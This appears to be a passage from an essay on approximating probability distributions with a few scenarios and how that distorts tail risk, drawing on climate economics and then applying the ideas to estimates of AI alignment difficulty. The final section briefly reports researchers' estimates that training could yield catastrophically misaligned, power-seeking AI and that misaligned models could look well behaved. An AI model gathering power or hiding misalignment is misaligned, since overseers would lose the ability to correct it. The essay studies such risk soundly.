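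E[X | Z > 1.645] = 6.16 × Φ(1.5 − 1.645) / 0.05 = 6.16 × 0.4424 / 0.05 = 54.5 years

The same method gives 0.82 years for the easiest half and 6.72 years for the next 45 per cent. The three values average 6.16 years when weighted by 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The average for the worst 5 per cent is also exact, because the third case is defined as that average.

Matching the mean and the worst-5% average doesn't even require the split below P95. Merging the lower 95 per cent into one case at 3.6 years leaves two cases, 3.6 and 54.5 years, which still match both measures. Five equal brackets give a worst-5% average of 22.9 years, ten give 36.1, and it takes 20 to match the result from the two cases. Accuracy on variance also depends more on where the points are placed than on how many there are. Hammond and Bickel found that five bracket means understated the variance of humped distributions by 13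 per cent on average, whereas three Pearson–Tukey points were almost exactly right.

But cases chosen to preserve tail risk can give misleading estimates of other quantities. With the 50/45/5 brackets, safety work succeeds 50 per cent of the time after three years and 95 per cent after ten, so the extra seven years appear to add 45 percentage points when the true gain is 25. If delay did harm equivalent to 30 points, it would look worthwhile under these brackets even though launching soon was better. The brackets preserve the average severity of the worst twentieth of cases, but they put a ten-year plan's failure rate at 5 per cent when it is actually 14.

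### How much the top case depends on assumptions

The calculation of 54.5 years depends on the analyst already knowing the shape of the tail, the hardest part of the distribution to assess. If the median stays at 2 years but the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1.2 instead of 1.5, the worst-5% average falls to 27 years. If the standard deviation is 1.8, the average rises to 114 years. An expert's P90 would move only from 9.3 to 20 years between those two distributions, and informed people might easily disagree about alignment by more than that.

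Two experts could agree on P10, P50, P90 and P95 and still need different top cases. If one believed the work could never take more than 65.5 years (P99 of the example), the average of that expert's worst 5% of outcomes would drop to about 42 years without changing any of those percentiles. For some distributions, the mean of the top bracket is infinite, a problem that arises with climate sensitivity.

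In financial data, too, extreme losses are rarely observed. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, argues that this scarcity makes model error unavoidable for measures such as the average of the worst 5% of losses. A common precaution is to calculate the worst result over a set of plausible distributions. Deo shows that standard versions of this precaution can severely inflate the estimated risk as the analyst looks further into the tail, and proposes a set calibrated to the tail to avoid the problem. Alignment strategists have no past cases to calibrate against, so they have to set their top case by judgement.

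When people write scenarios by hand, the tail may depend on just one of them. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) used 30 manually designed prompt templates to generate economic shocks for testing an investment portfolio. According to the paper, the entire upper tail would disappear without one of the templates, so the results should not be treated as estimates of a real distribution of stress. A workshop that produces only three alignment scenarios has the same weakness.

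Averaging the top bracket also hides rarer extremes. In the example, the hardest 1 per cent of cases need 126 years on average, but the longest case in the 50/45/5 set is 54.5 years. Splitting the top bracket gives a case of 36.7 years with a weight of 4 per cent and one of 126 years with a weight of 1 per cent, but this still hides the hardest 0.1 per cent. Whether to split further depends on whether doing so would change the decision.

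The brackets keep the worst-5% average exactly only if losses rise in proportion to the years needed. If the loss is the square of the years, the true worst-5% average is about 6,570, but the brackets give 2,971, the square of their 54.5-year tail case. The estimate is too low because merging the tail into one case removes the variation within it, as merging the middle does.

### What a small distance guarantees

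Mathematicians can bound the error of an approximation without knowing the payoff function exactly, so long as the payoff does not change too steeply. The bound uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Rujeerapaiboon, Schindler and colleagues (2017), in *Scenario Reduction Revisited*, describe it as a transport problem. A plan π moves an amount of probability π(x, y) from value x to value y, and the cost is the amount times the distance. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

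W(P, R) = min Σ π(x, y) |x − y|

where P is the original distribution and R the reduced one. For a continuous distribution, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose that the payoff difference Δ never changes by more than L units per year of difficulty. For any transport plan,

E_P[Δ] − E_R[Δ] = Σ π(x, y) (Δ(x) − Δ(y)) ≤ L Σ π(x, y) |x − y|

The plan that moves probability the shortest average distance gives the tightest bound. The same argument with the signs reversed bounds the error in the other direction, so the error is at most L × W either way.

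The Wasserstein distance from the example distribution is 5.3 years for the median alone, 3.6 for 25–50–25, 4.1 for bracket means at 25/50/25, and 3.4 for bracket means at 50/45/5. The earlier straight-line comparison had a slope of one unit per year, so the error with 25–50–25 could be at most 3.6 units. The actual error was 1.67 units.

Ordinary bracket means are further from the true distribution than 25–50–25, even though they have the right mean and 25–50–25 does not. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues note that the median of a group minimises the distance defined above, whereas the mean minimises a variant that squares each movement. Replacing the 25/50/25 bracket means with bracket medians shortens the distance to 3.5 years but lowers the estimated mean to 3.9. A short distance limits the error for every payoff of a given steepness, but it does not make the estimate of any particular payoff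 accurate.

The guarantee is much weaker for tail risk. With a single unknown, the Wasserstein distance is the average gap between the two distributions' percentiles. The entire gap could fall within the worst 5% of outcomes, so the error in the average of those outcomes can be up to 20 times the distance. For the 25–50–25 approximation, the limit is 72 years and the actual error is 41 years.

A payoff with a threshold has no maximum slope, so the bound does not apply to it. For example, moving a case with a 25 per cent weight from 10.1 years to 9.9 years adds at most 0.05 years to the Wasserstein distance, but it raises the estimated success rate of a ten-year plan by 25 percentage points. The useful measure for such payoffs is the largest gap between the cumulative curves, which Keefer and Bodily calculated for the shortcuts. The largest gap for the 50/45/5 brackets is 0.29, barely better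 than Pearson–Tukey's 0.315. It occurs just below 6.72 years, where a plan's true success rate would be 79 per cent but the estimate from the cases would be 50 per cent.

The bound also applies if the threshold is uncertain, but with three cases it is rarely very useful. If a plan's chance of success fell evenly from 100 per cent to zero over w years of difficulty, the slope would be 1/w, and the error for the 50/45/5 brackets would be at most 3.4/w. To guarantee an error below 10 percentage points, w would have to exceed 34 years.

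Having many unknowns makes matters worse. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues considered n equally likely scenarios, each described by several variables and none more than one unit from a central point. They asked how close the best m scenarios could come, using the squared version of the distance, and proved that the distance never exceeds

√((n − m) / (n − 1))

Some sets of scenarios reach this limit. Reducing 1,000 scenarios to three gives an error of 0.999, while replacing all 1,000 with the central point gives an error of at most 1. In the worst case, three carefully chosen scenarios are therefore hardly better than one, and the paper presents evidence that this is typical when there are many variables. Convergence Analysis's study of AI scenarios had 14 variables.

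### Choosing scenarios for a particular decision

Engineers planning power systems face a version of this problem. They may have hundreds of scenarios for demand and prices and need to cut them to a few dozen so that an optimisation program can run in reasonable time. The usual methods group similar scenarios and keep a representative of each group, which favours the centre of the distribution.

In *An Iterative Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework*, Zhuang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how reducing the number of scenarios affects tail risk. They modelled a "virtual power plant", in which a wind farm and a battery trade together on the electricity market. The operator has to commit to trades a day ahead without knowing net demand or prices, and wants to minimise the expected cost plus half of the average cost in the worst 5% of cases. Solving the problem with all 400 scenarios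 gave the best achievable plan. They then cut the 400 scenarios to 20 by several methods, found the best plan for each reduced set, and measured how much more it cost than the best achievable plan across all 400.

| Method | Worst-case scenarios kept (of 19) | Extra cost of the resulting plan |
|---|---|---|
| Five methods based on resemblance | 0 | 1.37–2.74% |
| Method concentrating on the tail | 9 | 8.86% |
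| Zhuang and colleagues' method | 3 | 0.73% |

All five resemblance methods discarded all the worst cases. The method that concentrated on the tail kept the most of these cases but produced by far the worst plan, because the operator also cared about expected cost and the reduced set represented ordinary days poorly. An AI strategist who replaced "easy, medium and hard" with three kinds of catastrophe could make the same mistake.

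The successful method grouped scenarios by their consequences. It started with a rough reduced set, found the best plan for that set, and calculated the plan's cost in each original scenario. It then chose new representatives to match the spread of costs, including the tail, and repeated the process. Two scenarios with very different demand curves could share a group because they cost the operator about the same, while two similar-looking ones could be separated. Adding scenarios steadily improved the plans from this method but not those from the resemblance methods. Arpón, Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli (2018), in *Scenario Reduction for Risk-Averse Stochastic Programs*, had earlier based a reduction method for conditional value at risk on the related idea of "effective" scenarios, whose removal would change the value of the best solution.

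*Problem-driven scenario generation* (Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace, 2015) explains why so much of a distribution can be merged without affecting tail risk. For each available decision, some outcomes fall in the worst 5 per cent. The risk region is the union of these outcomes across all the decisions. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, a measure that depends only on the tail doesn't change if everything outside the risk region is merged into a single point that is also outside it. If losses are linear in the unknowns and the point is the mean of the outcomes it replaces, the expected loss stays the same too. The pair of cases at 3.6 and 54.5 years relies on this result and goes further by merging the tail as well.

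Their method, aggregation sampling, draws random outcomes until it has enough from the risk region, keeps those and averages the rest into one scenario. They tested it on share portfolios, minimising the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of months for five assets and in the worst 1 per cent for ten. The returns followed bell curves fitted to FTSE 100 companies, so the researchers could calculate the best portfolio exactly. For each number of scenarios, they built 100 scenario sets with aggregation sampling and 100 with plain random sampling. At every size, aggregation sampling gave portfolios that were closer to the best one and varied less.

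*Scenario generation for single-period portfolio selection problems with tail risk measures* (2015), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested larger portfolios and heavier tails. With 20 assets, heavy-tailed returns and a focus on the worst 1 per cent, the average gap from the best portfolio was 3 to 5.6 times as large with plain sampling as with aggregation sampling, for the same number of scenarios. Merging scenarios in an existing set caused almost no error when the researchers knew the risk region. When they used the risk region of a normal distribution for returns that were not normally distributed, sets of 100 scenarios sometimes produced noticeable errors at the 1 per cent level. The errors nearly disappeared with 500 scenarios, but that is too many for a strategy discussion.

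The follow-up also shows that the advantage shrinks as the number of unknowns grows. For bell-curve returns and the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, about three-quarters of the probability lay outside the risk region with five assets, but only about a quarter with 30. The risk region combines every portfolio's bad outcomes, so it covers more of the distribution as assets are added.

Different AI strategies can have their worst outcomes in different scenarios. If alignment difficulty is the only unknown and every strategy does worse as difficulty rises, the hardest 5 per cent of cases are the worst for all of them, so a single bracket covering those cases is enough to represent tail risk. But a long delay might go worst when a rival launches first, even if alignment is fairly easy. Scenarios chosen only for extreme difficulty would omit that risk and make delay look safer than it is.

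### Sampling instead of choosing cases

Monte Carlo simulation doesn't require choosing cases, but most of its draws aren't extreme. Fairbrother and colleagues derive a formula showing that plain sampling needs n/q draws on average to get n draws in a tail of probability q. A hundred draws from the worst 5 per cent therefore take 2,000, and a hundred from the worst 1 per cent take 10,000. *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following* (2026), a study of ways to protect investments against crashes, simulated 2,000 paths and so had only about 20 in the worst 1 per cent. It advises readers to treat its curves for the deepest tail as qualitative.

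In the example distribution, the average of the worst 5% is 54.5 years. Estimating it from 2,000 draws gives a standard error of about 6.7 years. Reducing that error to 1% of the true value would take roughly 300,000 draws, because a few enormous values dominate the average.

Importance sampling estimates tail probabilities with fewer draws by sampling from a different distribution, g, that produces extreme values more often. It then weights each draw x by f(x)/g(x), where f is the true density, so that over-sampled outcomes count for proportionately less. For example, to estimate the chance of needing more than 20 years, an analyst could draw from a lognormal with a median of 20 years instead of 2, so that about half of the draws exceed 20 years. The table shows how many draws each method needs for a standard error of 10 per cent of the true probability, with the median of g set at the threshold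 each time.

| Years needed | True probability | Plain sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 | 6.2% | 1,500 | 190 |
| Over 100 | 0.46% | 22,000 | 300 |
| Over 200 | 0.11% | 93,000 | 350 |

Plain sampling is still adequate for a formula this simple, but the difference matters when each draw requires a slow model run. Importance sampling needs a well-chosen g. If g rarely produces some of the outcomes that matter, a few draws carry huge weights and the estimate can be less reliable than one from plain sampling.

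Both methods also assume the distribution is correct. If the standard deviation of the logarithm were 1.8 instead of 1.5, the chance of needing more than 200 years would be about five times as high, and taking more draws from the original distribution would never reveal this.

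## Climate sensitivity: what happened to policy advice when the tail was included

Climate economists also recommend policy without knowing how bad the worst outcomes could be. They have run similar policy models with a best guess, a narrow range and a wide distribution, so their results show how each choice affects the advice. The main unknown is climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average global temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, gave a best estimate of 3 °C and at least a two-thirds chance of a value between 2 and 4.5 °C.

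The distribution has a long upper tail because warming feeds on itself, for example by adding water vapour to the air, which traps more heat. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees, and λ₀ is the sensitivity without feedbacks, the total is

λ = λ₀ / (1 − f)

*Climate Response Uncertainty and the Expected Benefits of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reductions* (Newbold and Daigneault, 2008) calculates climate sensitivity as λ₀/(1 − f), where λ₀ is the sensitivity without feedbacks and f is the strength of the feedbacks, and uses a bell curve for f. If λ₀ is 1.2 °C and f is 0.6, sensitivity is 3 °C. Lowering f by 0.2 reduces sensitivity to 2 °C, but raising it by 0.2 doubles sensitivity to 6 °C.

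Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, put the chance of climate sensitivity above 7 °C at 5% and above 10 °C at 1%. Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010), in *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty*, fitted a lognormal distribution to these figures and the IPCC's. The 25–50–25 shortcut gives a mean of 3.26 °C, close to the distribution's 3.35 °C. But the shortcut's highest case is 5.7 °C, while the average of the distribution's worst 5% is 8.8 °C.

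The missing tail matters more the faster damages rise with temperature. For example, if warming is proportional to sensitivity and damages rise with the square of warming, a best guess of 3 °C understates expected damage by 39 per cent and the three cases understate it by 12 per cent. If damages instead rise with the fourth power of warming, the best guess understates expected damage by 88 per cent and the three cases by 54 per cent.

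### The tail and the damage function

The economist William Nordhaus built DICE, a widely used model that weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In the 2007 version, warming of T degrees destroys a share of world output equal to

aTᴺ / (1 + aTᴺ)

with N set to 2. Half of output is lost only at 19 °C. With N at 3 it is lost at about 7 °C, and with N at 4 at about 4.5 °C. Using best guesses throughout, DICE recommended a carbon tax that started at $7.40 per ton of carbon dioxide, and it took 200 years to end emissions.

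Ackerman and colleagues replaced two of the best guesses with distributions. They drew sensitivity from their lognormal distribution and N from a triangular distribution that ran from 1 to 5 and peaked at 2. To avoid running DICE up to 500,000 times, they rounded each draw to the nearest of 595 combinations of the two values. This grid was also a discretization, but it was fine and extended to a sensitivity of 35 °C. On smaller samples, it gave almost the same results as the exact draws.

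The average time to end emissions fell only from 200 years to 180. That average conceals large differences between combinations:

| Damage exponent N | Sensitivity of 3 °C | Sensitivity of 10 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 years | More than 100 years |
| 4 or 5 | 100 years or less | 30 years or less |

A high sensitivity speeds up the recommended cuts when the exponent N is 2, but Ackerman and colleagues found that economic disaster required both a high sensitivity and a high exponent. Such combinations have little effect on the average because they are improbable and the DICE formula caps damages at total output. The averages would be right if the distributions were reliable. The researchers had evidence for their sensitivity distribution, but they called their exponent distribution "arbitrary" and "fact-free" because nobody has observed an economy at such high temperatures.

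*High impact, low probability?* (Dietz, 2011) gave more weight to high climate sensitivity and severe damages in PAGE, the model behind the British government's 2006 Stern Review. The Review had used a triangular distribution for sensitivity, with a minimum of 1.5 °C, a peak at 3 °C and a maximum of 4.5 °C. This excluded values above 4.5 °C, which had about a 17 per cent chance on the IPCC's evidence. Dietz substituted a distribution fitted to a very large set of climate model runs, with a 99th percentile of 14 °C, and allowed the damage exponent to exceed its previous maximum of 3.

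In 1,000 draws with unrestricted emissions, the chance that damages would at some point equal or exceed all the world's consumption rose from zero to 5.9 per cent. The chance of such a catastrophe in at least one region rose from 2.3 to 14.4 per cent. Stabilising greenhouse gases at about 550 parts per million reduced the global chance to 1.3 per cent.

Both tails contributed to the chance of a global catastrophe, which was only 1.3 per cent when sensitivity was below 4.5 °C and 1.2 per cent when the exponent was below 2. Using the Stern Review's discount rate, Dietz put the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $445, with a 90 per cent range from $21 to $1,862. Dietz reports that fattening the tails raised this figure significantly, but doesn't give the figure with thin tails for comparison.

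The shape of the damage function can even determine whether uncertainty strengthens or weakens the case for action. Newbold and Daigneault calculated what share of their consumption people would give up to avoid warming. They combined 28 published ranges for climate sensitivity in two ways. Averaging them, which treats the studies as competing interpretations of the same data, produced a wide distribution, while multiplying them, which treats each study as independent evidence, produced a narrow one. They also used two damage curves with different shapes, both of which put losses at 2.5 per cent of output at 3 °C of warming and 50 per cent at 10 °C.

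In a simple model with one abrupt warming, using the wide distribution instead of average sensitivity alone multiplied the amount people would pay by nearly 20 with one curve and nearly 15 with the other. The narrow distribution made almost no difference. The researchers thought most climate scientists would favour something much closer to the wide one.

Newbold and Daigneault then switched to the gradual warming in DICE and kept the wide distribution. With an exponential damage curve, uncertainty multiplied the value of a large global emissions cut by about 5 and that of a smaller American one by about 7.5. With the other original curve, uncertainty had almost no effect. With Nordhaus's milder damage function, ignoring uncertainty made both policies look about 15 per cent more valuable. They attribute this reversal to damages levelling off as they approach total output, so that a wider spread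 of temperatures lowers average damage. The two original curves led to very different advice, although an analyst who considered only 3 and 10 °C could not have told them apart.

### Averaging the best policies

Ackerman and colleagues calculated their 180-year average from policies that are each the best for a world where sensitivity and damages are already known. They acknowledged that this amounts to assuming the truth will emerge soon. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, explain why such an average generally differs from the best policy for someone who must act before knowing sensitivity and damages.

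Let u(e) be the benefit of emitting e units today, and m(s) the future harm from one more unit if climate sensitivity is s. A policymaker who knows s should let emissions rise until the marginal benefit equals the harm, so that u′(e) = m(s). One who does not know s should equate the marginal benefit with the expected harm, so that u′(e) = E[m(s)]. Writing g for the inverse of u′, the two approaches give

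average of the best policies = E[g(m(s))]

best policy under uncertainty = g(E[m(s)])

For example, suppose that u(e) = ln e and that m(s) is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The best level of emissions is 1 if m(s) is known to be 1 and 1/3 if it is known to be 3, and the average of these is 2/3. The best level under uncertainty is 1/2, so averaging allows a third more emissions than is optimal. The two approaches agree if g is a straight line and later decisions would be the same in both settings. Standard utility functions violate the first condition, and Lemoine and Rudik consider the second unlikely to hold.

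Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, compared averaging the optimal policies for separate cases with solving a version of DICE in which the decision-maker remains uncertain every year. When damages were uncertain, averaging got the size of uncertainty's effect on policy wrong, and sometimes its direction. It could also produce contradictory advice, with deeper emissions cuts but less spending on them.

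Averaging did better in *Risk and Aversion in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Crost and Traeger, 2010), where it came "surprisingly close" to the right path when only sensitivity was uncertain. With Nordhaus's preferences, that uncertainty raised the best carbon tax by $20 to $40 per tonne of carbon, or about $5 to $11 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Uncertainty about the damage exponent also raised the tax, while uncertainty about the coefficient *a* lowered it slightly. Output after damages is convex in *a*, so uncertainty about *a* raises average output. *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning* (Jensen and Traeger, 2013) let the decision-maker learn about sensitivity over time and found that uncertainty about it raised today's best tax by about 25 per cent.

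AI strategists could make the same mistake by finding the best plan for each alignment scenario and averaging them. Suppose, in the example distribution, that success is worth 100 points and each year of delay subtracts 1.5. A government that knew the difficulty would allow the time needed, or none if the work would take more than 67 years, because the delay would then lose more points than success would add. Those plans average 4.9 years. For a government that does not know the difficulty, the best single plan is about ten years, which is worth 71 points, compared with 65 for the averaged plan. A government that could revise its plan as evidence came in might do better still, which is why Lemoine and Rudik favour models that produce a rule for responding to new information over a schedule fixed at the start.

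Official carbon prices have been slow to reflect this work. *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner, 2023) contrasts the US government's earlier central estimate of $51 per tonne of carbon dioxide with a model that explicitly represents decisions under uncertainty. That approach supports the Paris Agreement's warming targets, which are far stricter than the gradual path in the 2007 version of DICE. In January 2025, Executive Order 14154 disbanded the working group behind the official US figure and told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider eliminating the calculation from federal decisions. An agency that omits the figure is in effect assuming a single case, in which emissions do no harm.

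### When the mean is infinite

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" describes conditions in which the expected loss is infinite and so cannot be approximated. With few observations, an analyst is unsure of a distribution's spread as well as its centre, and this uncertainty fattens the tail. Weitzman combined a fat tail with a standard utility function, in which the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Society would then give up an unlimited amount of consumption today for one more guaranteed unit in the future.

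In Newbold and Daigneault's version, damages grow exponentially with the temperature rise T, and the result depends on an integral of the form

∫ exp(kT) p(T) dT

where p is the probability density and k is a positive constant. If p shrinks more slowly than an exponential, exp(kT) eventually outgrows it and the integral is infinite. This happens even with a lognormal, because the logarithm of its density falls only with the square of ln T, while kT rises in proportion to T.

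Newbold and Daigneault calculated the integral for three distributions of climate sensitivity, each with a median of 3 °C and a 95th percentile of 10 °C. Ignoring uncertainty, people would give up 0.0196 units of consumption now for one guaranteed unit in a century. A thin-tailed gamma distribution gave the same answer to four decimal places. The lognormal gave 0.0196 when they stopped integrating at 50 °C and 8 × 10⁴⁰ when they stopped at 10,000 °C. With the feedback formula's distribution, the same change in the limit raised the answer from 0.0197 to 5 × 10⁶⁴.

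Any finite set of cases has a finite mean, so it hides an infinite expected loss. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is 1/x, for x of 1 or more. The true mean is infinite, but an analyst who stops partway along the tail gets a finite estimate that reflects where they stopped. The 25–50–25 weights give 3.8, Swanson's weights give 4.1 and Pearson–Tukey gives 5.2. Integrating up to a limit M gives ln M, which is 4.6 for a limit of 100 and 13.8 for a million.

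According to Dietz, Nordhaus replied to Weitzman in 2009 by pointing to how public institutions treat other tiny risks of catastrophe. Governments spend only a few million dollars a year on asteroid research, and they allow biotechnology and nanotechnology research to continue despite the risks. If societies were willing to pay without limit to avoid a remote disaster, they would behave very differently. Dietz finds this comparison promising because it concerns institutions that govern risks to whole societies, though existing budgets may be too small.

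The infinity also depends on outcomes with no physical meaning. In Newbold and Daigneault's example, the lognormal distribution had to extend to nearly 3,000 °C before uncertainty raised the answer by more than 20 per cent. Ackerman and colleagues looked for signs of an infinite mean in DICE by increasing their sample from 1,000 draws to 500,000. If the mean were infinite, the average should keep climbing as larger samples include rarer disasters. It hardly changed, because DICE's damages and their effect on welfare do not grow fast enough.

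Economists can avoid the infinity by setting a maximum loss, but the result then depends on the maximum they choose. Weitzman's rough estimates, based on what people pay to reduce their own risk of death, suggested a cap of about 99 per cent of consumption. With Dietz's fat tails and the Stern Review's discount rate, the cost of climate change was equivalent to 11.7 per cent of current income per person with losses capped at 75 per cent of consumption, 15.5 per cent with a cap of 99 per cent, and about 20 per cent as the cap approached 100 per cent. De Bruin and Krishnamurthy instead changed the utility function in a later version of DICE so that even total ruin causes a finite loss of utility.

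Once losses are capped, the tail no longer determines the result by itself. With a cap of 99 per cent, Dietz's estimate of the cost fell from 15.5 to 8.4 per cent when the discount rate on future welfare rose from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent a year. The example distribution for safety work raises a similar issue. Its mean is finite, but it is lognormal, so the expected loss would be infinite if harm grew exponentially with the years needed. Anyone who believed harm grew that way would have to decide how bad the worst outcome could be before comparing strategies by expected value.

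## Alignment difficulty as three scenarios

Alignment difficulty has no unit of measurement, so researchers usually describe it by the kind of work that would be enough to solve the problem. The plainest three-way description is in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where the AI company Anthropic wrote that making advanced AI broadly safe could be anything from very easy to impossible and divided this range into three scenarios.

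In the optimistic scenario, existing alignment methods are largely enough. They include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI gives much of the feedback based on written principles. The main risks are then misuse and economic disruption, and Anthropic might shift effort towards helping policymakers. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but enough science and engineering can prevent it, so Anthropic's main job is to find safe ways of training AI and spread them. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic's role is then to collect evidence of this and warn governments and others so that they prevent the development of dangerous AI.

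### From three scenarios to ten levels

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew the same range as a graph with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs NP (an unsolved problem in computer science) and impossible. Sammy Martin expanded Olah's idea into the scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, where each level stands for the technique that would be enough to align AI. The bands in the table come from a sequel, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024).

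| Level | What is enough to align the AI | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, with no special effort | Easy |
| 2 | Human feedback, applied carefully | Easy |
| 3 | Human feedback extended by AI feedback | Easy |
| 4 | AI help in supervising work that people cannot check alone (scalable oversight) | Medium |
| 5 | The same, with AI also researching better supervision | Medium |
| 6 | Supervision that also inspects the AI's internal workings (interpretability) | Medium |
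| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems | Medium |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI generalises | Hard |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning | Hard |
| 10 | Nothing | Hard |

Martin warns that the levels are ordered but not evenly spaced, with big jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8. An average level therefore means very little; someone torn between levels 2 and 9 does not expect level 5.5. The order is still enough to work out the probability that the difficulty is at or below a given level. For example, the chance that interpretability-based supervision is enough is the total probability on levels 1 to 6.

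The sequel draws four example probability curves over the levels and suggests a research focus for each:

- A curve that peaks at the easy levels but has some weight on the hard ones, like the stated views of many AI labs, favours tackling the likeliest problems first.
- A flatter curve, more typical of evaluation and safety organisations, favours more work on the medium levels.
- A curve concentrated at the hard end, as among many supporters of an AI pause, makes medium-level work doubtful and suggests that improving RLHF could do harm.
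- A curve with a peak at each end supports theoretical work on very hard alignment, and arguably near-term techniques as well.

Someone who summarised the flat curve and the two-peaked curve by their averages might call both "intermediate", even though they lead to different research.

The alignment tax, a continuous measure, is the number of years needed to build advanced AI that people can be confident is safe, divided by the number needed without that requirement. Rough guesses are about 1 among researchers who think the problem is trivial, 1.1 to 1.5 at leading labs, and 2 or more among pessimists. For a project that would otherwise take ten years, these mean about no extra time, one to five extra years, and at least ten extra years. The ratio also depends on the speed of ordinary AI development. Five extra years is a tax of 1.5 on a ten-year project but 3.5 on a two-year one, though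 the safety problem may be equally hard in both.

A finer scale does not determine how much probability each case should get. An undecided analyst might give Anthropic's three scenarios equal probability, which makes the chance that alignment is unsolvable 33 per cent. Anthropic also mentions "medium-easy", "medium-hard" and "near-pessimistic" scenarios. Equal weights on the resulting five cases reduce that chance to 20 per cent, and equal weights on Martin's ten levels reduce it to 10 per cent. A government that would halt development if the chance reached 25 per cent would do so only in the three-case version, even though the analyst has the same knowledge of AI in all three versions.

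### Where researchers put the weight

Most of the evidence about alignment difficulty comes from models that people can still supervise. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, argued that this evidence does not rule out an Apollo-sized problem. He thought most current language models were fairly well aligned, but people could still judge them by reading their output. The misaligned behaviour seen so far was also easy to spot, often because the model had written out its reasoning.

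In early 2024 Hubinger estimated the chance that each of three kinds of training would produce catastrophic misalignment: 5 to 10 per cent for pre-training alone, in which a model learns to predict text; 10 to 15 per cent for reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned persona; and 20 to 25 per cent for reinforcement learning on long tasks that reward gathering resources and power. By late 2025 Hubinger had cut the pre-training figure to between 1 and 5 per cent, but thought that AI developers had not yet really encountered the problem with long tasks. Most of the reassurance therefore concerned pre-training, which Hubinger had already considered the least likely of the three to be catastrophic. If the other two figures are unchanged and the three risks are independent, the midpoints imply that the chance of at least one proving catastrophic fell only from 37 to 34 per cent.

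A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disagreed, arguing that the hard parts had been tested to some extent, because the methods used to build today's AI had shown that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that several researchers had become more optimistic by early 2026. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left an AI safety job, believing that current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had once put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 40–50 per cent but now put it at 5–8 per cent, even without further progress on alignment. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was more cautious and said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Anthropic's chief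 executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

These figures cannot serve directly as weights for the scenarios, because they describe different outcomes and most of them depend on how much safety work people will do as well as how much the problem requires. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that risk is "very elastic to how much people try" and that international coordination and heavy investment could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. In the example distribution, one year of safety work fails 68 per cent of the time and 15 years fail 9 per cent of the time, so two people who agree about difficulty could quote either risk if they expect different amounts of work.

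Good behaviour from current models may also be weak evidence about which end of the range is right. Anthropic cautions that the most pessimistic scenarios could look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose an analyst starts with a one-third probability on each scenario. She thinks reassuring results have a 90 per cent chance of appearing in the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, but only a 50 per cent chance in the intermediate one, where problems show up earlier. After seeing such results, she should put 39 per cent on each extreme and 22 per cent on the middle. This distribution has two peaks, the shape that three-point approximations handle worst.

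### Difficulty is not one quantity

*How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) tries to estimate the person-years of work behind each of Olah's labels, using rough estimates from AI models. Steam-engine safety took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. Apollo and the earlier rocketry that made it possible took 3.3 to 3.7 million. Mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 on P vs NP so far, and the post guesses that solving it might take 6,000 to 60,000 in total.

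Olah's labels are therefore not ordered by effort. P vs NP lies beyond Apollo on the graph but may need a hundredth of the work. It is hard because it seems to need a new idea that few people are qualified to look for, and a government cannot speed up that search just by hiring more people. The post argues that clear evidence of an Apollo-sized problem would justify far more funding, whereas evidence of something like P vs NP would justify a pause. An analyst who counted only person-years would treat P vs NP like steam-engine safety and might recommend modest funding for both.

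The post estimates that people have already put between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years into alignment, with a middle figure of about 10,000, and that the work is perhaps 10 to 20 per cent done. These estimates imply a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years at the middle figure and 18,000 to 270,000 over the whole range, a fifteenfold spread despite a serious effort to narrow it. The totals fit the post's conclusion that alignment looks harder than steam-engine safety but probably easier than Apollo.

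*How difficult is AI Alignment?* breaks difficulty into three factors, which are the type of AI, the tasks an aligned AI must perform to reduce overall risk, and the amount and complexity of feedback needed to make it perform them properly. For example, preventing cyberattacks may require a less capable AI than building self-replicating nanotechnology. Stephen McAleese had suggested plotting task difficulty against feedback complexity, but the essay keeps a single scale because people who expect one to be high usually expect the same of the other. The two are linked because, if alignment is hard, other developers are more likely to release misaligned AI, and countering it takes a more powerful aligned AI.

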